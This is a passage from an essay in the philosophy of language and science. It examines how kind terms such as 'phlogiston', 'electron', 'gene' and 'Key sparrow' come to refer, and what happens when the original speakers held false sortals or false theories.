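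Schloeder doubts that a term's history always settles such questions. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some products of radioactive decay were chemically inseparable from lead but differed from it in atomic weight. One of them, then called Radium G, had a weight of 206, against 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy was inclined to call it lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell considered it a different element. If the properties behind "lead" were chemical ones, Stanford and Kitcher's definition implies that Soddy was right and that Radium G had always been lead. Schloeder finds that chemists used both ways of speaking interchangeably for about a decade without debating which was correct, and concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" did not determine whether Radium G was lead.

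A causal theorist can reply that the chemists had no interest in semantics. Schloeder answers that they should have had one, because on the causal theory one choice preserved a truth about lead and the other changed the word's meaning to get rid of it. This seems too strong, since chemists could report every fact about weights and reactions in either vocabulary and so had little to lose by ignoring what "lead" had meant before. Their silence is only weak evidence that the question was open.

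### When one cause does not explain everything

The definition is harder to apply in biology. Weber asks whether "gene", as geneticists used it around 1940, already applied to the genes of bacteria, which nobody had yet discovered. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group had tied the word to experiments on fruit flies. In those experiments, genes lay in a line on the chromosomes, followed Mendel's laws of inheritance, and caused heritable differences when they mutated. Biologists now think of a gene as a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein or an RNA molecule. Weber therefore looks for a common function instead of a common inner structure, and tries coding as K.

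Coding fails the test because it does not explain Mendel's laws, which come from the way chromosomes line up and separate when germ cells form. So if the list includes Mendelian inheritance, "gene" has no referent. Dropping Mendelian inheritance would save the common cause and make room for bacteria, which do not show it. But the shorter list would no longer tie genes to chromosomes, and "gene" might then apply to too many other things involved in heredity, including factors outside the cell nucleus.

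Brigandt's example is homology, the relation between "the same" structure in different species, such as a human arm and a bat's wing. Evolutionary biologists call two structures homologous if both descend from one structure in a common ancestor. Many developmental biologists also count structures that repeat within a single body, such as the vertebrae of one spine, because they want to explain why the same structure develops repeatedly. A defender of Stanford and Kitcher could say that vertebrae were foils for the evolutionary biologists and samples for the developmental ones. Brigandt replies that nineteenth-century biologists never labeled vertebrae as foils. Their purpose was to compare species, which already excluded repeated parts of one animal.

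Brigandt concludes that people's purpose in using a term can help fix its reference directly, apart from any influence on which samples they choose. A hybrid theorist could instead write the purpose into the description, for example as "the sameness that lets us compare species". But such a description goes well beyond a list of properties that someone might observe in a sample.

### Naming an unseen cause

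When people introduce a term like "electron", they have observed only the effects of the thing they are naming. If the term just means "whatever causes these effects", it will almost always refer to something, as even "phlogiston" would, however bad the theory behind it. Hao (2026), in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports this as the standard complaint against pure causal theories. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, adds that such theories miss the scientific point of introducing new theoretical terms.

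Hao adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next day he finds his teacup broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has already inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks on the lettuces. Hao thinks that without such an inference, Smith has no particular thing in mind to name. This may conflate naming something with being able to recognise what it does later, since Smith could have named a rabbit without being able to tell whether it also broke the cup. Still, a name would be of little use in science if its users knew so little about the thing it named.

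Stathis Psillos, a philosopher of science, proposed a rule that makes the extra information a condition of reference. A term t refers to x if and only if

x causes phenomena Φ, and D(x),

where D describes how x is causally connected with Φ. The causal clause excludes things that happen to fit D but had nothing to do with the phenomena. D excludes causes that work in some other way. In 1999 Psillos wanted D to capture the properties that make x the kind of thing it is. By 2012 he thought that other stable properties would do, if they were enough to identify x.

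The word "neutron" shows why D is useful. Wolfgang Pauli used it in 1930 for an undetected particle that atoms emit in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. James Chadwick used it in 1932 for a heavy, uncharged particle that he had found in experiments. Physicists now say that Pauli was talking about neutrinos and Chadwick about neutrons. The two men were explaining different phenomena and had different causal descriptions in mind.

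The rule does not cover a term that is not yet tied to any phenomenon, such as Hao's example of Murray Gell-Mann's "quark" in 1964. Hao treats such a term as a plain description, which stands for something only if something fits it. Once experimenters have connected the theory with evidence, as they did for quarks in 1969, they can ground the term causally.

### Too thin or too rich

Psillos regarded how much to include in D as the most serious problem for his rule. If D includes very little, too many things fit it, and reference becomes nearly as easy as on the pure causal account. If D includes everything the theory says about x, a single mistake about x leaves the term without a referent.

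"Phlogiston" is the most important case for a hybrid theory to get right. If D includes the claim that phlogiston causes burning by escaping from the burning thing, nothing fits D and the word has no referent. A thinner description, such as "the chemical agent that burning bodies exchange with their surroundings", fits oxygen. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, thinks chemists at the time would have been justified in speaking of a "principle of combustion" in this neutral sense. So Psillos's rule gives the usual verdict, that "phlogiston" does not refer, only if D includes the direction of the exchange. It plausibly does, since the direction was central to the theory, but the rule doesn't specify which beliefs are central enough to include.

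Joseph Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" needs a description that says less. In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He thought the gas contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it. Nothing fits that description, but Priestley had a jar of what we now call oxygen, and it is hard to believe that he was not talking about it. D therefore has to leave out the phlogiston theory here, even though it had to include that theory to prevent "phlogiston" from referring to oxygen.

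Kitcher's solution was that Priestley used the phrase in two ways, sometimes for the gas in his experiments and sometimes for whatever fitted the theory. Hao develops this using Keith Donnellan's distinction between two kinds of speaker. A party guest who asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" is asking about the man in front of them, even if his glass holds water. If the head of a temperance society asks the same question because of a rumour that someone is drinking a martini, and nobody is, the question is about no one. On Hao's view, before Priestley isolated the gas he used the phrase like the head of the temperance society, and when he described his experiments he used it like the guest.

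"Electron" is the most worrying case, because physicists still use the word. Early researchers believed that every electron had a definite position and momentum at all times, and a fixed mass and charge. Quantum mechanics contradicts the first belief. In quantum field theory even the idea of a fixed mass and charge is controversial, and physicists can no longer assume that electrons are strictly countable. A rich D drawn from the early theory therefore fits nothing. Psillos expected scientists to avoid this by taking care to give a term enough description to identify its referent, but not so much that later theories couldn't refer to the same thing. Hao objects that the early physicists firmly held the false beliefs and had no way of knowing which of their beliefs to leave out.

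Rivat argues that even Psillos's revised rule can be too permissive or too strict. Psillos allowed "luminiferous ether", the supposed medium of light waves, to refer to the electromagnetic field because the two play a similar causal role. Rivat considers this too permissive, since James Clerk Maxwell's ether was a mechanical medium made of molecules and the field is not. The rule can be too strict for "gravity", which Newton described as a force acting instantly across space and Einstein described as the curvature of space-time. If D includes either account in full, it is difficult for the word to refer to anything in both theories, even though Newton's account works extremely well for most bodies that people encounter.

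### Adding the circumstances

Robert Nola had suggested a way round this in 1980. He said that a scientist who introduces a term T comes to hold a belief of the form "All T have power P which in circumstances C cause O", where O is the observed phenomenon. The description then has to be true only of what electrons do in the circumstances that scientists had studied.

This helps with the false belief about position and momentum. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum cannot fall below a very small constant (Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2). Early physicists studied electrons in cloud chambers, where charged particles leave visible tracks in vapour, and their measurements were far too coarse for this limit to matter. Hao says that in this setting an electron can correctly be described as having a definite position and momentum.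 The description holds at a level where physicists may neglect small quantum effects.

Nola's repair has two problems. Scientists often cannot identify the relevant circumstances until they have a later theory. For example, they could not explain why Newton's mechanics works at low speeds until they had relativity. Nola also noticed that if P fixes the reference of T, then "T has P" seems to become true a priori, so nobody needs evidence for it. Hao replies that the description only helps a speaker to have the referent in mind and does not become part of the word's meaning. This reply works for later speakers, who can borrow "electron" without knowing anything about P. It is less clear that it works for the person who introduces the word. Kripke accepted that someone who fixes a reference by description can know a priori that the thing, if it exists, fits the description, even when the description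 is not part of the meaning.

### Staying within the theory's range

Rivat proposes a way to decide which part of a description fixes reference before a better theory arrives. Every quantitative theory makes accurate predictions only over some range of parameters, such as distance, speed or mass. Rivat restricts both parts of Psillos's rule to that range. The referent must be something that can exist within it, and the part of the description that fixes reference must be about what happens there.

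Rivat's main illustration is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and some bounced back. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, heavy, positively charged centre, and he used the particles' energy to set an upper limit on its size. A cluster of protons and neutrons also satisfies his description. But his experiments could not detect structure that fine, so on Rivat's account "atomic nucleus" referred to the compact charge as a whole, and not to individual neutrons. If Rivat is right, someone reading a very detailed world model has a reason to prefer a coarse candidate variable to the many finer ones beneath it.

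The best cases are effective theories, which physicists write so that the limits of the theory appear in its equations. Rivat rewrites Newton's law for a body of mass m falling towards the Earth, of mass M, as

m d²r/dt² = −(GMm/r²) × [1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …],

where r is the distance from the Earth's centre, G is the gravitational constant, and r₀ is a short distance at which the law is likely to break down. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on stand for the effects of physics that Newton left out. Physicists can usually assume that they are somewhere around 1. General relativity later shows that r₀ for the Earth is about nine millimetres, so at the Earth's surface the first correction is roughly one part in 700 million and the second is far smaller. Whatever physicists discover about gravity at very short distances, it will hardly change what the law says about falling stones. This is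 a good reason to expect the word "gravity", restricted to that range, to keep its referent when the theory changes.

The same test counts against "phlogiston" and "ether" without relying on hindsight, because each term depended on a claim its users could not check. Phlogiston theorists had evidence that burning bodies exchanged something with their surroundings, but their experiments could not establish whether it went in or out. Nineteenth-century physicists had evidence that light behaves like a wave, but none about molecules in the ether.

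This commits Rivat to realism about levels. Nuclei have to be as real as the particles that make them up, and Newtonian gravity has to be a real relation between bodies even though general relativity describes something else. Galileo's "heaviness", which he took to be an inner quality of falling bodies, is harder to fit in. Rivat suggests that near the ground, if we leave the Earth out of the description, Newton's force per unit of mass may count as a quality of the falling body, but admits that many details are missing. A critic could fairly ask whether this makes reference too easy again. Outside physics, "range of parameters" also has to mean something looser. For phlogiston, it covers the types of substance and reaction that chemists had studied, as well as weights and volumes.

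Hao raises two further objections. First, if reference holds only within a range, it is unclear why "electron" should stand for the same thing in low-energy and high-energy physics. Second, Priestley's account of his gas was not accurate within any range, so restricting it cannot explain how he referred to oxygen.

### Knowing how to do the experiment

Hao's own solution relies on scientists knowing how to carry out their experiments even when their theory is wrong. Hao divides D into two parts. One lists the causal properties by which scientists detect the referent. The other describes how to build the experimental apparatus, how to run it and in what surroundings. Early physicists did not know where quantum mechanics would limit their theory, but they knew how to build a cloud chamber, and anyone who follows their instructions today will still detect electrons. Similarly, Priestley's method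 still produces oxygen, and a candle still burns in it "with an amazing strength of flame".

The person who introduces the term must know these details, although they can point to the apparatus instead of reciting them. They may not know which details matter. If the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, the description might include that location, and "electron" might then seem to apply only to electrons there. Hao answers that an over-specified description does no harm, because the meaning of the word is just its referent. Physicists introduced "electron" and "beta particle" through different experiments, and could later discover that the beta particles of radioactive decay were electrons.

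This shows that the instructions need not be part of the meaning, but they still have to fix the right referent. Northern electrons fit the over-specified description at least as well as electrons in general do. Hao can say that the hemisphere is only a condition of the test, and that a southern electron belongs to the kind because it would leave the same track if someone brought it north. This seems right, but it assumes that speakers were naming a kind whose members stay the same when they move, which is the sort of information a sortal was meant to supply.

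A second danger is operationalism, the view that a scientific term means no more than the procedures for measuring or producing something. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, has argued that stable procedures fix a term's reference. But the experiments that chemists explained by phlogiston were stable too, and people can still repeat them. Hao therefore relies on the causal properties to distinguish electrons from phlogiston. Under the conditions of the early experiments, electrons had the properties that physicists ascribed to them, but no ingredient causes burning by escaping under any conditions.

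It is hard to decide which causal claims belong on the list. Hao's list for Priestley's gas includes the bright candle flame but leaves out the claim that the gas absorbs phlogiston. Hao's list for phlogiston includes the claim that it escapes. A chemist who described phlogiston only by its part in well-known reactions would have had the neutral "principle of combustion", which fits oxygen. Hao can defend the difference by saying that Priestley had isolated his gas and could test what it did, whereas nobody had isolated phlogiston. But then Priestley's causal contact with the gas explains more of his success than his description does.

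## What happens to reference when the sortal is false

Priestley could be wrong about a whole theory of combustion. Someone who coins a word for echidnas while thinking "animal species" is much less likely to be wrong, but could still be mistaken about what sort of thing is in front of them. Jutronić reports that Devitt and Sterelny hold that the grounding fails when this happens.

Papic points out that this brings back the difficulty about ignorance and error that made causal theories attractive in the first place. We can state the charge in four steps:

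1. On the hybrid theory, a person grounds a kind term only if the sortal they have in mind is true of the sample.
2. People who ground kind terms sometimes have a false sortal in mind.
3. In some of those cases, the term refers anyway.
4. So the hybrid theory gives the wrong verdict in those cases, and for the same reason as descriptivism: it allows a speaker's mistake about a thing to prevent the speaker from referring to it.

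The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so a defender of the hybrid theory has to relax the requirement in step 1, deny that the people who ground words make such mistakes, or deny that a word refers when the person grounding it makes one.

### How much of the old objection returns

Ignorance is only a small problem for the hybrid theory. The settler who mistook echidnas for hedgehogs, for example, still succeeded in naming the echidnas. Only a mistake about the sort itself would prevent the grounding, as in Papic's example, where kangaroos turn out to be angels.

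The effect of a false sortal also depends on who makes the mistake. On a descriptivist theory, a confused speaker fails to refer, but other speakers still succeed. On the hybrid theory, a confused speaker who borrowed the word still refers. But if everyone who grounded the word had the same false sortal in mind, it has no referent for anyone, including those who borrowed it. Failures should therefore be rarer than under descriptivism, but each one affects the whole community that uses the word.

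Kripke's original argument also rested on better evidence. Devitt knows of no philosopher who has rejected the intuition that people can name Einstein or Cicero while knowing next to nothing about them. Rejecting it would mean that many everyday names fail to refer to the people they should. Rejecting an intuition about angelic kangaroos would have much smaller consequences. To be as convincing as Kripke's cases, steps 2 and 3 need examples of mistakes that people have actually made about the sort of thing they were naming.

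### Whales, magnets and water

On Devitt and Sterelny's theory, people who borrow a word do not need a true sortal, so most people who took whales for fish are no problem for it. The theory still has to account for the people who grounded "whale". A hybrid theorist could suggest that "fish" once covered more or less anything that swam in the sea, so it was true of whales. Or perhaps a sailor who thought of the creature as a fish also thought of it as an animal, and "animal" was the sortal that helped fix the reference. Historians of language could check the first suggestion. The second needs a reason for choosing "animal" over "fish", especially since the sailor would probably have said "fish" if asked what the creature was.

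The philosopher Richard Miller, whom Reinikainen quotes, gives the example of medieval scholars who referred to magnets despite being very wrong about their underlying nature. Miller asks how they could have been mistaken about magnets without referring to them. This example does not seem to threaten Devitt and Sterelny, because the scholars were wrong about why lodestones attract iron but could see that a lodestone was a kind of stone, and a sortal need not include more than that. Miller's question is also not decisive, because people can have false beliefs about particular stones that they can see and hold, whether or not their word for the kind has a referent. Inquisitors, for example, had false beliefs about their prisoners, but it doesn't follow that "witch" referred to anything.

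Water is a similar case. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, quotes Putnam's remark that Aristotle regarded water as one of the elements and still successfully referred to it. Although "element" was a false sortal for water, "liquid" was a true one, and Aristotle presumably learned the word for water from other people anyway. McDowell also mentions evidence that makes Aristotle's success less certain. According to the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, Aristotle used the Greek word for water for what condensed from heated wine as well as from sea water. The liquid from the wine would have contained some alcohol, so if Lloyd is right, Aristotle's word may not have referred to quite the same thing as a modern chemist's.

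In each of these cases, people's more specific classification was false, but a broader sortal ("animal", "stone" or "liquid") was available and true. This makes step 2 harder to establish from the history of science than the examples suggest.

### Witches and races

Words for kinds of people are more difficult. Almost everyone accepts that "witch" has no referent. The hybrid theory's explanation is that the descriptions were false, but Reinikainen disputes this. He imagines that most of the people called witches had strange powers from Martian technology they had found, and that they formed a cult to protect the secret. We might then say that witches were real and that people had been wrong about where their powers came from. If so, "witch" fails to refer in the actual world because the accused had nothing in common that made them a distinct kind, not because people believed false things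 about them.

Reinikainen warns against putting too much weight on such stories, and a hybrid theory could also explain this one. "Person with magical powers" is false in the Martian story if magic requires the Devil, but "person with strange powers" is true. A hybrid theorist can say that "witch" would have referred in that world because a reasonable sortal would have been true there.

Reinikainen notes that the accused really did all belong to one kind, that of people whom others treated as witches. Some philosophers say something similar about race. Mallon (2017), in *Social Construction and Achieving Reference*, discusses theorists who hold that racial terms refer to categories created by social practices, and that people widely mistake these categories for natural kinds. Mallon thinks it far from clear that the two claims are consistent.

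On a strict hybrid theory they look inconsistent. If the people who grounded a racial term thought of its referent as a natural kind of human being, and no such kind existed, the grounding failed. Timing is also a problem, because if classifying people by race helped to create the races, there were no races to name when the classifying began. Multiple grounding could solve the timing problem, since people continued to apply the words after the social categories existed. But it would not correct the sortal, which stayed false for as long as people took races for natural kinds.

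Racial terms are probably the best real-life evidence for step 3. Many people used them for centuries under a false sortal, and if the terms refer to social groups, the strict hybrid theory is wrong about them. But a hybrid theorist can answer that racial terms have never referred to anything, so anyone using the case against the theory would first have to win an argument about what race is.

### Cats, sparrows and an elephant

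Philosophers have relied heavily on invented cases because the real ones are so disputable. Kripke's demon cats were a variation on Putnam's example in which cats turn out to be automata. The hybrid theory again implies that there were never any cats, which neither philosopher accepts.

The demons are less of a problem than the automata. In the sortal "animal species", only "animal" is false of a species of demon, while "species" is still true and still indicates the level of classification. Neither word is true of a batch of machines.

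Kripke speaks only of an inclination to say that the demons are cats. His example is a word that people have used for thousands of years for creatures they live with, and we would surely go on calling those creatures cats even if they turned out to be demons. Step 3 requires the stronger claim that the word referred to them all along.

In an example from Amie Thomasson, which Reinikainen quotes, ornithologists believe they have discovered a race of sparrows in the Florida Keys and name it the "Key sparrow". Every specimen turns out to be an animatronic bird planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson concludes that there are no Key sparrows, as the hybrid theory implies. Max Deutsch, who defends purely causal grounding for kind terms, agrees that the naming fails, because he thinks speakers introduce some terms by description and this is one of them. Reinikainen disagrees with both and thinks that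 "Key sparrow" refers to the machines.

In a story by Mallon, Adam meets a large, strange creature in a forest and names it an "elephant". He intends to name an animal species, but the creature is a robot. The hybrid theory again implies that the naming fails, but this time Deutsch says it succeeds. Reinikainen objects that the two stories are very similar, and that Deutsch has no test other than intuition for whether a speaker is naming by description or by causal contact alone.

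A difference between the names might explain the split. "Key sparrow" contains "sparrow", so anyone who calls a thing a Key sparrow also classifies it, whereas Adam's word was new and classified nothing. If the ornithologists had called their discovery a "keebo", it would be much easier to accept that keebos turned out to be machines. Some of our reluctance about the sparrows may therefore come from the name, in which case Thomasson's example supports the hybrid theory less than it seems to.

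### Failing to name one thing and naming another

Defenders of the hybrid theory can reply that some groundings ought to fail, as most people think the grounding of "phlogiston" did. Kripke also thought naming could go wrong. McDowell cites his remark that if about half of the original samples of gold had been one substance and half another, people might have spoken of two kinds of gold or dropped the word. Kripke also considered people who mistake specimens of a familiar kind for a new kind because they have observed them badly.

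That last case is also a problem for Devitt and Sterelny. Suppose ornithologists see house sparrows dusted with yellow pollen and announce a new species, the "gilded finch". We would naturally say that there are no gilded finches. But "bird species" is true of what they saw, so on Devitt and Sterelny's theory the name should refer to the house sparrow. Stanford and Kitcher's theory does better here because house sparrows would be among the foils, the things the ornithologists meant to exclude. Requiring the sortal to be true is therefore not enough to make reference fail in every case where we want it to.

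Reinikainen agrees that the ornithologists in the Florida Keys failed to name a species of bird, but he argues that they may have accidentally named a kind of machine. People often fail to do one thing and thereby do another, and he thinks the hybrid theorist has to explain why naming should be different.

What a speaker names seems to depend partly on what the speaker intends to name, since the same causal contact can accompany the naming of a cat, its colour or its species. The machines in the Keys belong to several kinds, because they are imitation sparrows, products of one workshop, examples of one design, and bundles of wire and plastic. The ornithologists did not intend to name any of these kinds, so something else must select one. Reinikainen proposes that it is a super-explanatory property, meaning one that accounts for most of the machines' other features, and that this property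 consists of their maker, design, function and materials.

He also finds it plausible that people would keep the name for the machines once they learned of the hoax. But they could be giving an old word a new grounding, so this doesn't settle whether the original grounding succeeded. Sentences that people wrote before the hoax came out are more revealing. Suppose a field guide stated that Key sparrows gather near power lines, and the machines did gather there. The sentence was true if the original grounding succeeded and not true if it failed, even though every observation behind it was accurate. Neither answer seems absurd. Reinikainen allows that we might call the term empty simply because we had decided to stop using it.

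### No candidates and too many

A false sortal and an overly broad one cause different problems. Let K be the set of kinds to which the sample belongs, and S the set of kinds that fit the sortal. The candidates for the word's referent are the kinds in both sets:

candidates = K ∩ S.

When a settler names an echidna under the sortal "animal species", there is exactly one candidate referent, and the grounding succeeds. When Adam names a robot under the same sortal, there is no candidate, because a robot belongs to no animal species. If the settler thinks only "animal", the sortal is true but leaves several candidates, including echidnas, monotremes and mammals, so the qua problem remains.

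A false sortal leaves no candidate referents, so a repair has to admit exactly one. A repair that admits several replaces reference failure with indeterminacy.

The most obvious repair is to let the speaker fall back on a broader sortal. Adam might think of the creature as an animal species or, failing that, as some kind of physical object, and the first true description would fix the reference. This works for Kripke's demons, because "species of creature" is true of them and still indicates a level. It works badly for the robot, because "kind of physical object" is true not only of its kind but of all the kinds that caused trouble in the Florida Keys, which were the design, the workshop's products and machines in general. If the list ends with "kind of thing", hardly any grounding will ever fail, and even "witch" may have a referent of some indeterminate sort.

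We would also need to know what determines which fallback a speaker has. Most people who name an animal never consider what the name would refer to if the animal were a machine.

McDowell's discussion of Aristotle suggests a more informative fallback. He asks what intention could connect Aristotle's word for water with ours, given that Aristotle could not have intended to describe water within modern chemistry. McDowell proposes an intention to describe how things behave in relation to their parts or components. He doesn't insist that Aristotle had this intention, only that it would do what Putnam needed. As a fallback, it would let the word refer to whatever has the composition that explains how the sample behaves, even though the sortal "element" is false. This suits chemical substances fairly well but would be less useful for echidnas, since an animal's parts help explain the features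 it shares with other mammals as well as those of its own species.

### The benefit of the doubt

Perhaps a speaker's fallback is whatever they would say on learning the truth. Putnam proposed something similar for scientific terms in 1978, the principle of the benefit of the doubt. As Hao explains, it applies when someone makes a factual mistake and so picks out a referent by a description that nothing fits. We should then assume that they would accept a reasonable reformulation of the description. Niels Bohr described electrons wrongly in his early work, but he would have accepted corrections, and later did, so Putnam counts his early uses of "electron" as referring to electrons. Putnam denies that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen, because the reformulation required is too drastic to be reasonable.

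Hao objects that Putnam gives no criterion for what is reasonable. The success of the original theory cannot be the criterion, since phlogiston theory was also successful for a time. Cummiskey suggested that if later scientists developed a rough description into a successful theory, we have grounds for thinking that the original term referred to something real. This later success is good evidence that the term referred, but it is not obviously what made it refer.

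One clear advantage of applying the principle to sortals is that it might justify different verdicts on the sparrows and the elephant without appealing to bare intuition. The ornithologists were adding a bird to their records and would probably withdraw the name if they learned that the bird was a toy. Adam wanted a word for the enormous thing in the forest and might happily keep the word even if it named a kind of robot.

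This solves the qua problem only if Adam's reformulation would be specific enough to leave one candidate. "I meant that model of robot" would do that, but "I meant those machines" would leave many. He may also have no settled answer until somebody asks, and his reply could then be a new decision about the word rather than evidence of what it meant before. Even so, this repair is better than a general fallback, because the new sortal can be as specific as the old one and comes from the speaker's own reasons for wanting a word.

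### Partial reference

Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that a term can refer partially to more than one thing. His example was Newton's word "mass". In relativity, physicists can distinguish a body's proper mass m₀, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, and nothing that Newton knew or did favoured one over the other. Field concluded that "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence is true if it is true on either reading, whichever we choose, so Newton could truly say that the Sun has more mass than the Earth. "A body's mass never changes with its speed" is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass, and so is neither true nor false.

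Raatikainen, in *Indeterminacy and reference*, recommends adding this idea to the causal theory, as Devitt did with his notion of partial designation. Raatikainen thinks everyday kind terms can tolerate some indeterminacy. We may not be able to say exactly how pure water must be, but a liquid with no hydrogen or oxygen is not water, however much it looks like water. He thinks this is enough for the arguments against descriptivism.

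Partial reference is a sensible response to a sortal that is true but too broad. It leaves the qua problem unsolved but makes it matter less, because many sentences have the same truth value whichever candidate we choose. It doesn't help when the sortal is false, because then there are no candidates for the word to refer to, even partially. The exception is a mixed history, in which some people grounded "whale" under "fish" and others under "animal". Raatikainen notes that on Devitt's view a word can apparently refer in part and fail in part, which seems a fair description of this case.

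Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, object that partial reference conflicts with Putnam's main claim about Twin Earth. In the sixteenth century, nobody on Earth could have distinguished water from XYZ, the similar liquid on Twin Earth. Putnam claimed that if someone had pointed at XYZ then and said "this is water", the sentence would have been false. But if "water" partially referred to both liquids because speakers couldn't distinguish them, the sentence would only have been indeterminate.

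The objection is fair if the candidates for "water" include a kind as broad as *watery liquid*, which also includes XYZ. It fails if speakers had something like "substance with a single underlying nature" in mind, since that would exclude the broad kind. The broad kind was the only way "water" could refer to XYZ, because the samples on Earth contained none. Partial reference therefore works best when a sortal has already excluded the broadest candidates.

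### Letting later theorists decide

Iikawa and Sasaki's own solution is temporal externalism, the view that later events can help determine what people's words referred to earlier. In the eighteenth century, for example, people identified gold as the metal that dissolves only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum passes the same test. When chemists encountered platinum, they distinguished it from gold, but they could have chosen to call both metals "gold". If they had, temporal externalists say, the word would have covered platinum all along.

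Iikawa and Sasaki develop this into a theory with two conditions. Both involve a core causal description, which picks out the property that explains a kind's other properties. For water, this description would be "composed mainly of H2O".

- **Success:** a kind term refers to x if and only if x alone satisfies the core causal description that the relevant later theory associates with the term.
- **Identity:** an earlier term and a later one stand for the same thing if the earlier speakers associated their term with some set of descriptions D that the later theory also accepts, and the later theory's core description explains why D holds. Two terms can also be linked through a third that meets this condition with each of them.

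A later theory is relevant if the people who hold it are disposed to regard their use of the term and the earlier use as about the same thing.

Antoine Lavoisier, one of the discoverers of oxygen, falsely believed that it was the source of all acids. But he also associated the word "oxygen" with a gas that certain experiments produce. Modern chemists accept this description and can explain it, so on Iikawa and Sasaki's account Lavoisier referred to oxygen. A false sortal would not prevent reference any more than Lavoisier's false belief about acids did. If cats were demons rather than animals, people would still be right that they have whiskers and catch mice, and a future expert on demons could explain why.

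Iikawa and Sasaki defend the view against two objections that Reinikainen raised in 2022. The first is that if later speakers decide what earlier ones meant, it is hard to see how the later speakers could ever be wrong. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that the later theory's core description may be false or fail to pick out a single kind, or later speakers may misidentify what the earlier ones associated with the word. If Lavoisier's experiment had not isolated oxygen, modern chemists' wish to interpret him charitably would not make his word refer to it.

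Reinikainen's second objection is that nothing in the future can help explain how people used a word in the past. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that a later theory helps us evaluate whether the earlier use succeeded. This seems true but does not quite meet the objection. A historian may need modern chemistry to find out what substance Lavoisier had in his apparatus, but the substance was there whether or not anyone developed modern chemistry.

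The theory answers the qua problem better than the other repairs in one respect, because a mature science can supply a far more precise description than any sortal the first speakers had. But later scientists may make incompatible choices. Suppose chemists in one country had counted platinum as gold, chemists in another had not, and both groups thought they were talking about what their ancestors called "gold". Iikawa and Sasaki's conditions then seem to give the ancestors' word two different extensions. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference is relative to a background theory and always provisional, which makes this less of a contradiction but also means that nobody can yet say for certain what a word in current use refers to.

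Hao adds that the theory lacks a causal link between a term and the phenomena that led people to introduce it. Iikawa and Sasaki's treatment of Twin Earth shows this weakness. They hold that our chemistry settles what sixteenth-century English speakers meant by "water", but not what their twins meant, because our chemists are disposed to count the liquid on Earth as water and the liquid on Twin Earth as something else. A causal theorist can explain that the chemists are right to do so because the liquid in sixteenth-century English wells was H2O.

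## Whether causes alone can fix the kind

Each of these repairs still relies on a description, whether from the first speakers or from later scientists, while a pure causal theory uses none. If the pure theory is right, the settler who coins "echidna" needs no sortal, so a false sortal can't make the grounding fail and the regress of sortals never begins. But its defenders must then solve the qua problem without appealing to what the settler takes the animal to be.

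Richard Miller in 1992 and Max Deutsch in 2021 both argued that causation explains how a word comes to refer to one kind rather than another, because causes produce their effects in virtue of some of their properties and not others. If hot acid breaks a glass beaker, for example, it does so by being hot, not by being acidic. So perhaps an animal that belongs to many kinds can cause someone to introduce a word in virtue of belonging to just one of them.

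### Learning to recognise a kangaroo

For Miller, the important effect is a new ability. Jutronić gives his condition. A speaker S can use perceptual contact with a thing x to ground a word in the kind Q if

x, as a member of Q, causes S to acquire a reliable ability to tell Qs from other things.

Miller keeps the ability that Sterelny's first answer required, but adds a requirement about how the speaker acquired it. The speaker learned to recognise kangaroos because the animal was a kangaroo, not because it was a tourist attraction. Miller thinks any description the speaker comes up with is a mere by-product, and points out that children who know fewer than a hundred words easily learn "dog" and "cat".

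It is harder to separate kangaroos from marsupials in this way, because every kangaroo is a marsupial. Miller relies on two counterfactuals. If the animal had been a marsupial but not a kangaroo, would it have taught the speaker to recognise marsupials? And if it had been a kangaroo but not a marsupial, would it have taught the speaker to recognise kangaroos? Jutronić objects that the speaker meets a kangaroo and a marsupial at once, and that the counterfactuals can't determine which ability takes priority. This objection seems too quick, because if the animal had been a wombat, it would have taught the speaker to recognise wombats and not marsupials in general. That is some reason to think that the kangaroo didn't teach the speaker to recognise marsupials either. The second counterfactual is less useful, because a kangaroo that isn't a marsupial is probably impossible.

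Requiring any ability to recognise a kind's members is also a problem. Jutronić points out that people can refer to a kind without this ability, as the argument from ignorance and error showed. Reinikainen agrees, and gives the example of someone who has seen only very hairy cats and hesitates to call a hairless one a cat, even though it is one.

In the doctoral dissertation *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic objects that recognising a kangaroo is already a mental state about kangaroos, and one that can be mistaken, so Miller explains what a word is about by relying on what a mental state is about. Papic makes the same complaint about Maddy's appeal to the structure of the namer's brain. The brain cells that respond to horses may miss one in the dark, and may respond to a distant cow that looks like a horse. To keep the cow out of the extension of "horse", Maddy adds that the word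 refers to a natural kind that the cells detect imperfectly. But the cells also respond to the light that the horse reflects and to the image on the retina. Something has to determine that the word refers to the horse rather than to the light or the image, a difficulty known as the distality problem.

### Adam's elephant

In Deutsch's account, a speaker can name a kind without recognizing it. Suppose the large, strange creature Adam meets in the forest is a real elephant. Adam says, "I dub this an 'elephant'." According to Deutsch, the creature caused him to say this by being an elephant, not by being a mammal, or loud, or grey. Adam presumably wanted to name something, but Deutsch holds that Adam's reference does not depend on any particular thought about what the creature is.

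Deutsch does not define causal relevance, so Papic reconstructs a test from the works he cites. Suppose an event c with property F causes an event e with property G.

- F is causally relevant if, had c not been F, e would not have been G.
- F is causally irrelevant if, had c not been F, e would still have been G.

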